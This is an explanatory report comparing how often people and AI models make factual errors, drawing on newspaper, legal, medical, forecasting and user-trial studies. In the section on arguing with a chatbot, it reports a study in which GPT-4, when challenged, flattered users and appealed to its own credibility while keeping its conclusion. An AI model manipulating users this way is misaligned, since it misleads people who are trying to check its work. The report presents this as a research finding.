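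Scores like these can fairly be compared with those of a model that answers the same questions from memory and may say that it doesn't know. They are a poor comparison for OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts, because the models in those tests could search the web and because survey respondents are asked questions they would not have chosen to answer. SimpleQA also counts abstentions separately, but it uses different questions, so a model's score on it can't be compared with the public's 46%.

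### Errors in newspapers

American researchers have been checking newspaper articles for errors since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local papers and asked the people cited in them to look for mistakes. About 46% of the articles he analysed had at least one, even though reporters can look things up and usually have an editor.

Scott Maier used much the same method in a far larger study published in 2005. The researchers sent each of 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers to one of its sources, with a questionnaire about errors and how serious they were, and received 3,287 responses. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) later compared the findings with European results.

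Maier's study found errors in 61% of stories. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that this figure includes subjective errors, meaning information that is technically correct but misleading. Sources found factual errors in 48% of the stories. They most often complained of being misquoted (21% of stories), followed by wrong headlines (15%) and wrong numbers (13%). The most common subjective complaint was that the story left out essential information (28%). Eight American studies between 1936 and 2005 found errors in 41% to 61% of stories, according to a table from Maier's paper that Jonathan Stray reproduces.

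People quoted in a story are not neutral judges of it. In a 1982 study by Tillinghast, reporters often insisted they had been accurate, and he concluded that much of what sources perceive as error is a difference of opinion. Blankenburg found that sources judged reporters they knew more leniently. Still, a check that didn't depend on sources gave a similar result. In 2009, Irish researchers fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%).

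Many of the errors were small. American sources rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). There were also few per story. Slate gives figures for what appears to be part of the same data. About 69% of 3,600 sources replied, and they spotted 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, or roughly 1.05 errors for every story returned. If each story made 40 checkable statements (an invented but plausible number), about 2.6% of them were false, which is within Panko's range for simple tasks.

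Newspaper errors also cluster, as errors in models' answers probably do. If the average of 1.05 errors per story had been spread at random, about 65% of stories would have had at least one (1 − e^−1.05). The actual share was about 49%, so some stories must have had far more errors than others.

The 48% is best compared with results from tests that count answers with a factual error of any size, such as Forum AI's finding that nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections contained one, though the texts differ in length and in who judged them. Comparing the 48% with the 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers that contained a major error would be unfair to reporters, because most of the newspaper errors would not have counted as major. The 45% that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found is more comparable to Maier's 61%, though it includes only significant problems.

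Newspaper errors also matter for the Stanford audit of six chatbots, which used BBC reports as its answer key. Maier's sources found wrong numbers in about one story in eight. The BBC may well be more careful than an American regional newspaper, but some of its figures are probably wrong too.

#### What published corrections reveal

Printed corrections don't show how often newspapers make mistakes. Slate reports that the papers in Maier's study corrected 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories, about 2%. Corrections do show what kinds of mistakes people make. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 correction notices from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, where all three work or have worked. In 121 notices, the writer had used the wrong word, most often a wrong name, such as "Washington State" for "Oregon State". Another 79 concerned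 a wrong number or unit.

About a fifth of the corrections were for slips in typing or haste. Writers had picked a Japanese character that sounds the same as the right one, written 2 tons for 20,000 tons, or given a price per barrel that was really per gallon. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one of these three kinds among 620 false answers from two collections of model errors. The comparison is rough because researchers had deliberately induced 375 of the 620 errors, and newspapers tend to correct mistakes that are easy to prove.

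### Professionals at work

Professionals make simple slips at about the same rate as everyone else. Panko gathered figures from around 10,000 code inspections at companies including Cisco and AT&T. Inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people who built spreadsheets on their own made errors in 3.9% of cells.

Small error rates add up across the cells of a spreadsheet, as they do across the claims in a long answer. If 3.9% of cells are wrong, errors are independent, and any error makes the total wrong, then a total that depends on 10 cells has a 33% chance of being wrong. The chance rises to 63% with 25 cells and 98% with 100. Panko observes that many people who are told that 5% of formulas are wrong put the chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. With just ten formulas, it would already be 40%.

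Audits of spreadsheets in actual use support this arithmetic. Panko combined six studies in which inspectors, most of them from commercial auditing firms, spent days on each spreadsheet. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the 85 spreadsheets. One study covered seven spreadsheets British taxpayers had submitted with their taxes, and six had errors. The sample is small, the audits date from 2001 or earlier, and companies may pay for an audit mainly when a spreadsheet is complicated or already under suspicion. An error in a cell also may not change a figure that anyone uses. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a professional's final answer is wrong.

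Experience reduces slips in familiar tasks less than most people expect. Panko's sources suggest that newcomers make about twice as many errors as experienced workers, and that error rates fall little after about six months. The gap between a professional and the public can be much wider on questions of knowledge. An accountant, for example, would presumably get far more than 46% on the finance questions.

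Professionals do have colleagues who check their work, but checkers miss many errors. In his 2008 paper, Panko reports that one person inspecting a program finds 40% to 60% of the errors, and a group finds 70% to 80%. In 2016 he put the figure for one person at 20% to 40%, so these estimates are rough. Inspectors find omissions especially hard to notice. In one experiment, people had to work out the cost of building walls from the crew size, the number of days and the hours per day. More than half of their errors were omissions, usually of one of those numbers.

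The human error rates for code can reasonably be compared with the error rate of a model that writes a program in one go without running it, if the model's errors are counted per line. Most coding tests for models instead run the finished program and grade the whole task as pass or fail. A model that can run its code and fix what fails should be compared with a programmer who can do the same.

### Asking someone else

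A survey that stops people from getting help leaves out a large part of how they avoid mistakes. Someone who doesn't know which insurance to buy can ask a relative, a colleague or an adviser. If everyone who chose "don't know" on the eight finance questions had asked an adviser who is wrong 10% of the time, the share of wrong answers would have risen from 23% to 26%, but the share of right answers would have risen from 46% to 73%. A model that answered every question and got 26% wrong would therefore look far better than people answering from memory, but would do no better than people who asked that adviser whenever they didn't know.

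The 10% is invented, and the quality of real advice varies. People who don't realise they are wrong won't ask for help, and those who do ask must be able to tell good advice from bad. On the question about unsuitable investment advice, 36% of adults answered "don't know", the highest share for any of the eight questions, and fewer than half answered correctly. In the same survey, 19% of adults said they had used an AI tool to get information about personal finance, but only 4% used one at least once a month to help manage their money.

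## Who errs less when both answer the same questions?

When people and models take the same test, the best models now usually match or beat the people. But the people tested have mostly been professionals and rarely ordinary adults. Most of the tests also grade the quality of answers instead of counting errors, so the side with the higher score may not have made fewer errors.

### Legal research

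*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared AI products with lawyers on 200 questions typical of private practice. A group of law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers experienced in legal research, provided by another US law firm, answered the same questions with the same instructions. They had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI.

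Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the mark, the quality of the citations 40% and presentation 10%. Overall, the lawyers who answered the questions averaged 69%, and the four products averaged between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81%. These lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire.

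Answers could lose points without being wrong, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong. Graders gave three points to a correct answer with only minor omissions, two or one to an answer that was right in substance but flawed, and none to a wrong or missing answer. Someone who earned two points on every question would score 67% without getting any of them wrong. The lawyers scored lower than the AI products but had fewer zeros, so they may have given fewer wrong answers. This is uncertain because a product also got a zero when it crashed. Counsel Stack and Midpage returned nothing seven times between them, and on 18 other occasions a product reported that it could not find the material it needed.

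The lawyers tended to lose marks by being brief. They scored 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, because they gave the general rule and left out the exceptions, which the AI products explained. On a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California, the lawyers recognised that the subject was securities and got full marks. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some took the question to be about real estate. Either kind of mistake could lose a client money, so marking the lawyers down for the missing exceptions was reasonable, but they would have done better on a test that counted only false statements.

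One of the study's results is inconsistent with its overall averages. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. Those figures imply an overall gap of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the reported averages are only 5 to 9 points apart. The 31-point figure must come from a different calculation, and the overall averages are safer to rely on.

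Vals AI also lets companies withdraw their products before publication, which probably makes AI look better than it is. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. But ChatGPT, a general product, scored 80% on accuracy, so the absence of some specialist products can't explain the whole result.

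### Medicine

OpenAI has compared models with doctors on two versions of its HealthBench test. The first, from 2025, has 5,000 medical scenarios. GPT-4.1 marks the answers against about 48,000 grading points, and its marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with one another. OpenAI reported that answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than answers written by physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

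The second version, HealthBench Professional (2026), covers questions from clinicians and gives the doctors better conditions. A physician in the relevant specialty did each task, with web access and no time limit, according to an abstract reproduced by Wizwand. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the doctors scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT designed for clinicians. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which would put it about 20 points ahead of the doctors if OpenAI has kept the scoring the same.

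These scores are not error rates either. Physicians write a list of criteria for each task, worth up to 10 points each, with negative points for unsafe advice. Suppose a good reply should tell the patient to stop taking a medicine (10 points), order a blood test (6) and describe the warning signs (4), and that a reply loses 5 points for recommending an unsafe substitute. A doctor who writes only "stop taking it" gets 10 points out of 20. A model that covers all three points but also recommends the unsafe substitute gets 15, a higher score than the doctor's, even though only the model's answer contains a dangerous error.

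A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 6 points. The deduction removes some of the advantage, but a doctor who writes three sentences to a colleague will still lose credit for leaving out details the colleague may not have needed.

The choice of tasks probably worked against the models. OpenAI included conversations that were difficult for its recent models at about 3.5 times their natural rate, and about a third of the examples come from physicians who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Tasks were not similarly selected for being difficult for doctors. But OpenAI also built the test, chose the style of answer it rewards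 and used one of its own models as the grader. The models' lead in score is large enough to take seriously, but it is weak evidence of which side gives more wrong or harmful advice.

#### Counting harmful advice

NOHARM comes closer to measuring that. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases for benefit or harm. A model or doctor makes a severe error by recommending a seriously harmful action or by omitting one whose absence could cause serious harm. Omissions accounted for about three quarters of the models' errors.

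PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports results from an earlier version of the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 13.1, GPT-5 made 14.5 and GPT-4o mini made 40.1. Ten board-certified specialists in internal medicine worked through a representative subset of the cases, and the best models scored 9.7 percentage points higher than they did on safety (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 12.5).

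The comparison is somewhat hard on the doctors, because they were generalists tested on cases that a generalist had already found difficult enough to refer. Specialists in each field would presumably have done better. For comparison, NOHARM's baseline of doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, according to AMBOSS, which sells one of the AI products in the study.

Smaller studies suggest that whether models or people make fewer errors depends on the kind of question. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, models and physicians took the same exam in prenatal diagnosis. The models did at least as well as the physicians on factual recall, and two models got every matching question right. On questions that described a patient's history and test results, even the best model was up to 25 points less accurate than the chief physician. One senior doctor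 is a narrow human baseline, but the contrast between recall and judgement would be hard to see in an overall average.

In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, 263 paediatric residents and specialists answered 61 multiple-choice questions with pictures of childhood rashes. ChatGPT and Gemini scored above the range estimated for the median specialist, though their accuracy varied a lot between diseases.

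#### An 80% failure rate with no doctors to compare

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, which unfolded in stages as they would in a clinic. The models did worst at the differential diagnosis, the early list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Many failed more than 80% of these questions. Once they had all the findings, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*.

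An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Across all the stages, the same models had an average accuracy of 81% to 90%, so partly correct answers must have earned some credit, given the high failure rates. On that measure, differential diagnosis was about 21 points behind final diagnosis, a much smaller gap than under the all-or-nothing rule.

Doctors would probably have failed many of these questions too. Suppose a question has ten options and a doctor judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance of judging all ten correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so this doctor would fail about 40% of the questions. At 85% per option, the doctor would fail about 80%, which is close to the models' failure rate. A doctor would also fail a question by disagreeing with the answer key about one borderline condition.

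Rao and colleagues tested no clinicians and state that the study was not designed for comparisons with people, so the 80% figure can't show whether doctors would have failed less often than the models. They also ran the models without web search or optional reasoning settings, so a patient using a current chatbot would get help from a stronger system. Their warning against letting these models diagnose patients unsupervised may well be sound even without a comparison to doctors.

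### Paid work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on paid work, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. An experienced professional and a model do the same task. Expert graders then pick the better result or declare a tie, without knowing which is which. The public set has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. When OpenAI published the first results in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of its comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, scored 13.7%, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*.

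In April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied against professionals 84.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's launch tables for its later models don't include this comparison. In July, OpenAI instead gave GPT-5.6's results on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA ranks models by comparing their work with each other's, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, so it doesn't measure whether their lead over people has grown.

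Newer models don't always do better on these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version of GDPval-AA. Under the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time.

Graders may prefer work for reasons other than accuracy. In the first results, OpenAI singled out GPT-5 for its accuracy, yet GPT-5 won or tied less often than Claude Opus 4.1. For example, suppose a model makes a serious error in 10% of tasks and a professional in 4%. Graders catch every error and never choose the model's work when it has one, but otherwise choose it 90% of the time because it is better organised. The model then wins 81% of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.9) despite making serious errors two and a half times as often as the professional.

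Real graders will also miss some errors, as the inspectors in Panko's spreadsheet studies did. A wrong formula deep in a well-presented workbook is easy to overlook. Ties are also hard to interpret, because two pieces of work can be equally good or share the same mistake. GDPval is strong evidence that professionals now often like a model's work at least as much as a colleague's, but someone would have to count the errors in both to find out which has fewer.

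### False stories and search engines

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, tested whether six chatbots would repeat foreign propaganda (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. All six chatbots pointed out that the premise was false.

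On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR marked anything less as muddled or a complete failure. Meta AI, for instance, wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

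No people answered these questions, so the test can't show whether chatbots are harder to fool than people. NPR instead compared the chatbots with search engines. For this comparison, a chatbot failed only if its answer didn't challenge the story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient because a search engine passes with one accurate link, even if nobody clicks on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did.

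A person who reads the results might do better or worse than the page as a whole, since some would find the one accurate article and others would believe the first headline. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic", but he was guessing. Google objected that the questions are rare in normal use, which is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of everyday errors. The test is better suited to showing what happens when much of the available material is false. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

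### Forecasts

Questions about the future have one great advantage for a comparison like this, which is that neither side can have seen the answers. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Exaggeration doesn't pay. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.21, but one who claims to be certain can expect 0.30.

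ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its leaderboard converts the Brier score into an index using the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier). A perfect score is 100% and an uninformed guess scores 50%, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the results. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest come from databases of things such as share prices and economic statistics.

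In 2024, superforecasters, members of the public and models all answered the same 200 questions, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later reported that their lead had narrowed to 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. Models seem to have caught up sooner. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models with a process for searching and filtering the news, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

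Two sides can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally good. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two sides were equally good, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. Those values are too high to prove that superforecasters are better, but a real difference could still emerge as more questions are resolved.

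The larger problem is that the two sides no longer answer the same questions. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and their questions don't overlap with the ones the latest models answered. FRI adjusts each score for question difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters averaged 0.10 on questions where a typical forecaster scored 0.16, and a model averaged 0.08 on easier questions where a typical forecaster scored 0.12. The model has the better raw score, but the superforecasters beat the typical forecaster by more. The adjustment is sensible, but FRI acknowledges that it becomes less reliable over time.

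The superforecasters' score also rests on few questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the leaderboard, counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 database questions for them. Because the two types of question have equal weight in the overall score, each market question matters about nine times as much as a database question. On the market questions, the superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi about a point more, while someone who copied the market price would score about 71. Anyone who can look up the price could therefore achieve much of either score.

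Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, has a commercial interest in their staying ahead, but some of its objections are good. In *Not So Fast*, it complains that FRI is comparing improving machines with a human score frozen in 2024. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster points out that so many AI systems are entering that one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 88%. Luck is a less likely explanation on database questions, where 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on FRI's preliminary leaderboard, although some of those entries come from the same developers.

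The human score also has an advantage, because it is a group's median forecast. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted that a crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so comparing it with a single model is unfair to the model. This objection matters less for Cassi, whose system also combines several forecasts.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests in which professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, clearly in three of them, and by the widest margin in the last. Having both forecast at the same time is a better design than ForecastBench's comparison with old human forecasts, but these results are more than a year old. In July 2026,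 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the very best human forecasters were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months.

FRI plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn, which should show whether they or the AI models are ahead. The result matters less for a comparison with ordinary people. Superforecasters forecast much better than most people, so a system that comes close to them almost certainly forecasts better than a typical adult.

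### Where people have led

SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. It was designed to be easy for people and hard for models, so it favours people, whereas Humanity's Last Exam is hard for everyone. Nine people averaged 83.7%, according to SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4% and Claude Fable 81.9%.

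The newest score may have passed the human one. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in early September, but marks the figure as unverified. It describes the nine people as native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, each of whom answered 25 randomly picked questions. If all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, and differences between the nine people make it wider. Both Claude scores are within that range, so neither the models nor the people have a reliable lead.

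People kept a far larger lead on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, studied 458 human players for *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Two months later, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using a setup with OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. With that setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup.

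A human score of 100% on such puzzles can also mislead. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, it means only that at least two people solved each task at least in part. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports no known case of one person solving all 120 tasks used to rank models. These puzzles show that a human lead can disappear quickly, but they measure how well someone learns unfamiliar rules, so they are weak evidence about whether people or models make fewer factual errors.

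The table covers the main comparisons that included people.

| Test | People | Who leads | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US legal research, Vals AI | Experienced lawyers; two weeks, no generative AI | AI products, by 5 to 9 points | Fairly firm on quality; the lawyers had fewer zeros |
| HealthBench Professional | Doctors in the relevant specialty; web access, no time limit | Best models, by about 20 points | Firm on score, weak on errors; OpenAI built and graded the test |
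| NOHARM | Ten specialists in internal medicine | Best models, by about 10 points on safety | Fairly firm against generalists; specialists in each field untested |
| Prenatal diagnosis exam | Physicians, including a chief physician | Models level or ahead on recall; chief physician ahead on patient cases | Weak, because so few doctors took part |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Models, which won or tied up to 84.9% of comparisons | Firm on preference, weak on errors |
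| ForecastBench | Superforecasters, last tested in 2024 | Roughly level | Weak until the new human round |
| Metaculus contests | Professional forecasters | People, up to mid-2025 | Firm for that period, uncertain now |
| SimpleBench | Nine non-experts | Roughly level | Weak, because of the small sample |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 458 human players | Astra on OpenAI's setup | Uncertain, because the score depends heavily on the setup |

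## Do people who consult a model end up with fewer wrong answers?

Most of the tests so far gave a model a complete, well-written question and graded its answer. Someone using a chatbot has to write the question and then decide how much of the answer to believe, and either step can go wrong. In randomised trials, researchers assign people by chance to use a chatbot or an alternative, then compare how well they do. In the trials closest to everyday use, people with a chatbot did about as well as people who looked things up in the usual way, but the main trials used models from 2024.

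### Medical self-assessment

Many people already consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about one in eight of all US adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Health authorities are interested too. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* quotes a strategy paper in which Britain's National Health Service envisages a "new gateway to the healthcare system".

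Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, gave about 1,300 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants used a chatbot, and a control group used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35%, no better than the control group.

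The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. For example, someone might mention a bad headache but leave out the stiff neck that makes it urgent.

A simple calculation shows that a more accurate model would barely help users here. Suppose a user names the right condition only if they describe the case well enough, the model identifies the condition, and they pick it out of the answer. If the model identifies it 95% of the time and users succeed 35% of the time, users complete both of their steps about 37% of the time (0.35 ÷ 0.95). A perfect model would therefore raise their success rate only from 35% to 37%. This simplifies the trial, since some people would have named the condition unaided, but it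 explains how a model can score almost perfectly on a test and still be of little use to the people who consult it.

Newer models could still do much better if they ask about the missing symptoms or put the urgent advice first, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with them. *CARE-Bench* gives an example from May 2026, a ChatGPT-5.5 reply that did not make it easy for a layperson to see what to do immediately, though a single reply chosen to illustrate a problem is weak evidence. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice have mostly measured what people intend to do. The 35% therefore fairly describes people using 2024 models on written scenarios, but it may not hold for people describing their own symptoms to a current model.

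### Voters and political facts

Looking up a political question takes less skill than describing an illness, because the user can usually type in the question as it stands. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of looking up political questions, carried out for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The researchers asked 1,147 UK residents how strongly they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again.

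Doing research led people to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The improvement was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with search, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

Luettgau and colleagues call the two groups' changes in belief nearly identical, which is true of the best estimate, but the trial didn't prove that chatbots and search are equally good. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that. The benefit of using a chatbot could have been about a third smaller than the benefit of using search, or about half again as large.

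The trial also measured changes in agreement rather than the number of wrong answers. Someone whose agreement with a false statement falls from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale has improved but still believes it. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. They found no difference between either version and the ordinary one, which is reassuring about short sessions on these topics.

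Two American experiments had similar results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no help before asking them about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantially more than Google users. A chatbot restricted to good material may help more. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official voter guide and others a conventional digital guide. The chatbot improved people's answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence.

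These results matter because many voters now use chatbots, though exactly how many is unclear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 13% of eligible voters used one for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In response to another question in the same survey, only 9% listed chatbots among their sources of political news.

### Arguing with a chatbot

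Users who suspect a mistake often challenge the chatbot. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it. It first added statistics and supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised more care, but kept the same conclusion. If challenged again, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals to its own credibility. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. Most likely, 244 took part and 72 of them tried to check the model's work.

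Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable view. Walsh also doesn't report how often the consultants gave in to a wrong recommendation, so the study is better evidence about how GPT-4 argued than about how many errors resulted.

The BCG Henderson Institute reports that in an experiment designed with several of the same researchers, people who used GPT-4 for business problem-solving did 23% worse than people who didn't. Participants didn't challenge GPT-4's wrong answers, even when the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong.

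A chatbot that backs down too easily is no better. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions the familiar reply in which a chatbot admits it was wrong and then makes another mistake. Challenging an answer is useful only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones. If it backs down 30% of the time in both cases, the user can't tell from its reaction whether the answer was right, and would do better to look for another source.

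### How often people accept wrong answers

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, about 75% of those asked about checking what chatbots tell them said they did it at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study in which 66% of employees trusted a model's output without checking. Both figures can be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten does check some of the time, but may well also be counted as trusting output without checking.

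Experiments are more informative because researchers can control when the model is wrong. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. They secretly instructed the chatbot to give some people correct answers and others confident wrong ones. People accepted the wrong answers about 80% of the time. In one of the experiments, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

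Access to a chatbot can also make people stop saying that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming each is a share of all answers.

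| | Right | Don't know | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| AI available | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| AI available, with a financial incentive | 16% | 8% | 76% |

The number of wrong answers tripled, mostly because people who would have said they didn't know gave an answer instead. The researchers chose a model that was usually wrong on these questions, so that relying on it could not be sensible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rely on bad advice, but it provides almost no information about how often they get it.

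Whether relying on a model does harm depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose someone working alone gets 20% of questions wrong. With a model, they accept all of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and correct the rest. If the model is wrong on 5% of questions, they end up wrong on 4%, a fifth of their error rate alone. If it is wrong on half, they end up wrong on 40%. The model helps as long as it is wrong on fewer than 25% of questions. With a good model, most people would therefore gain by accepting its answers, even though they would accept most of its mistakes.

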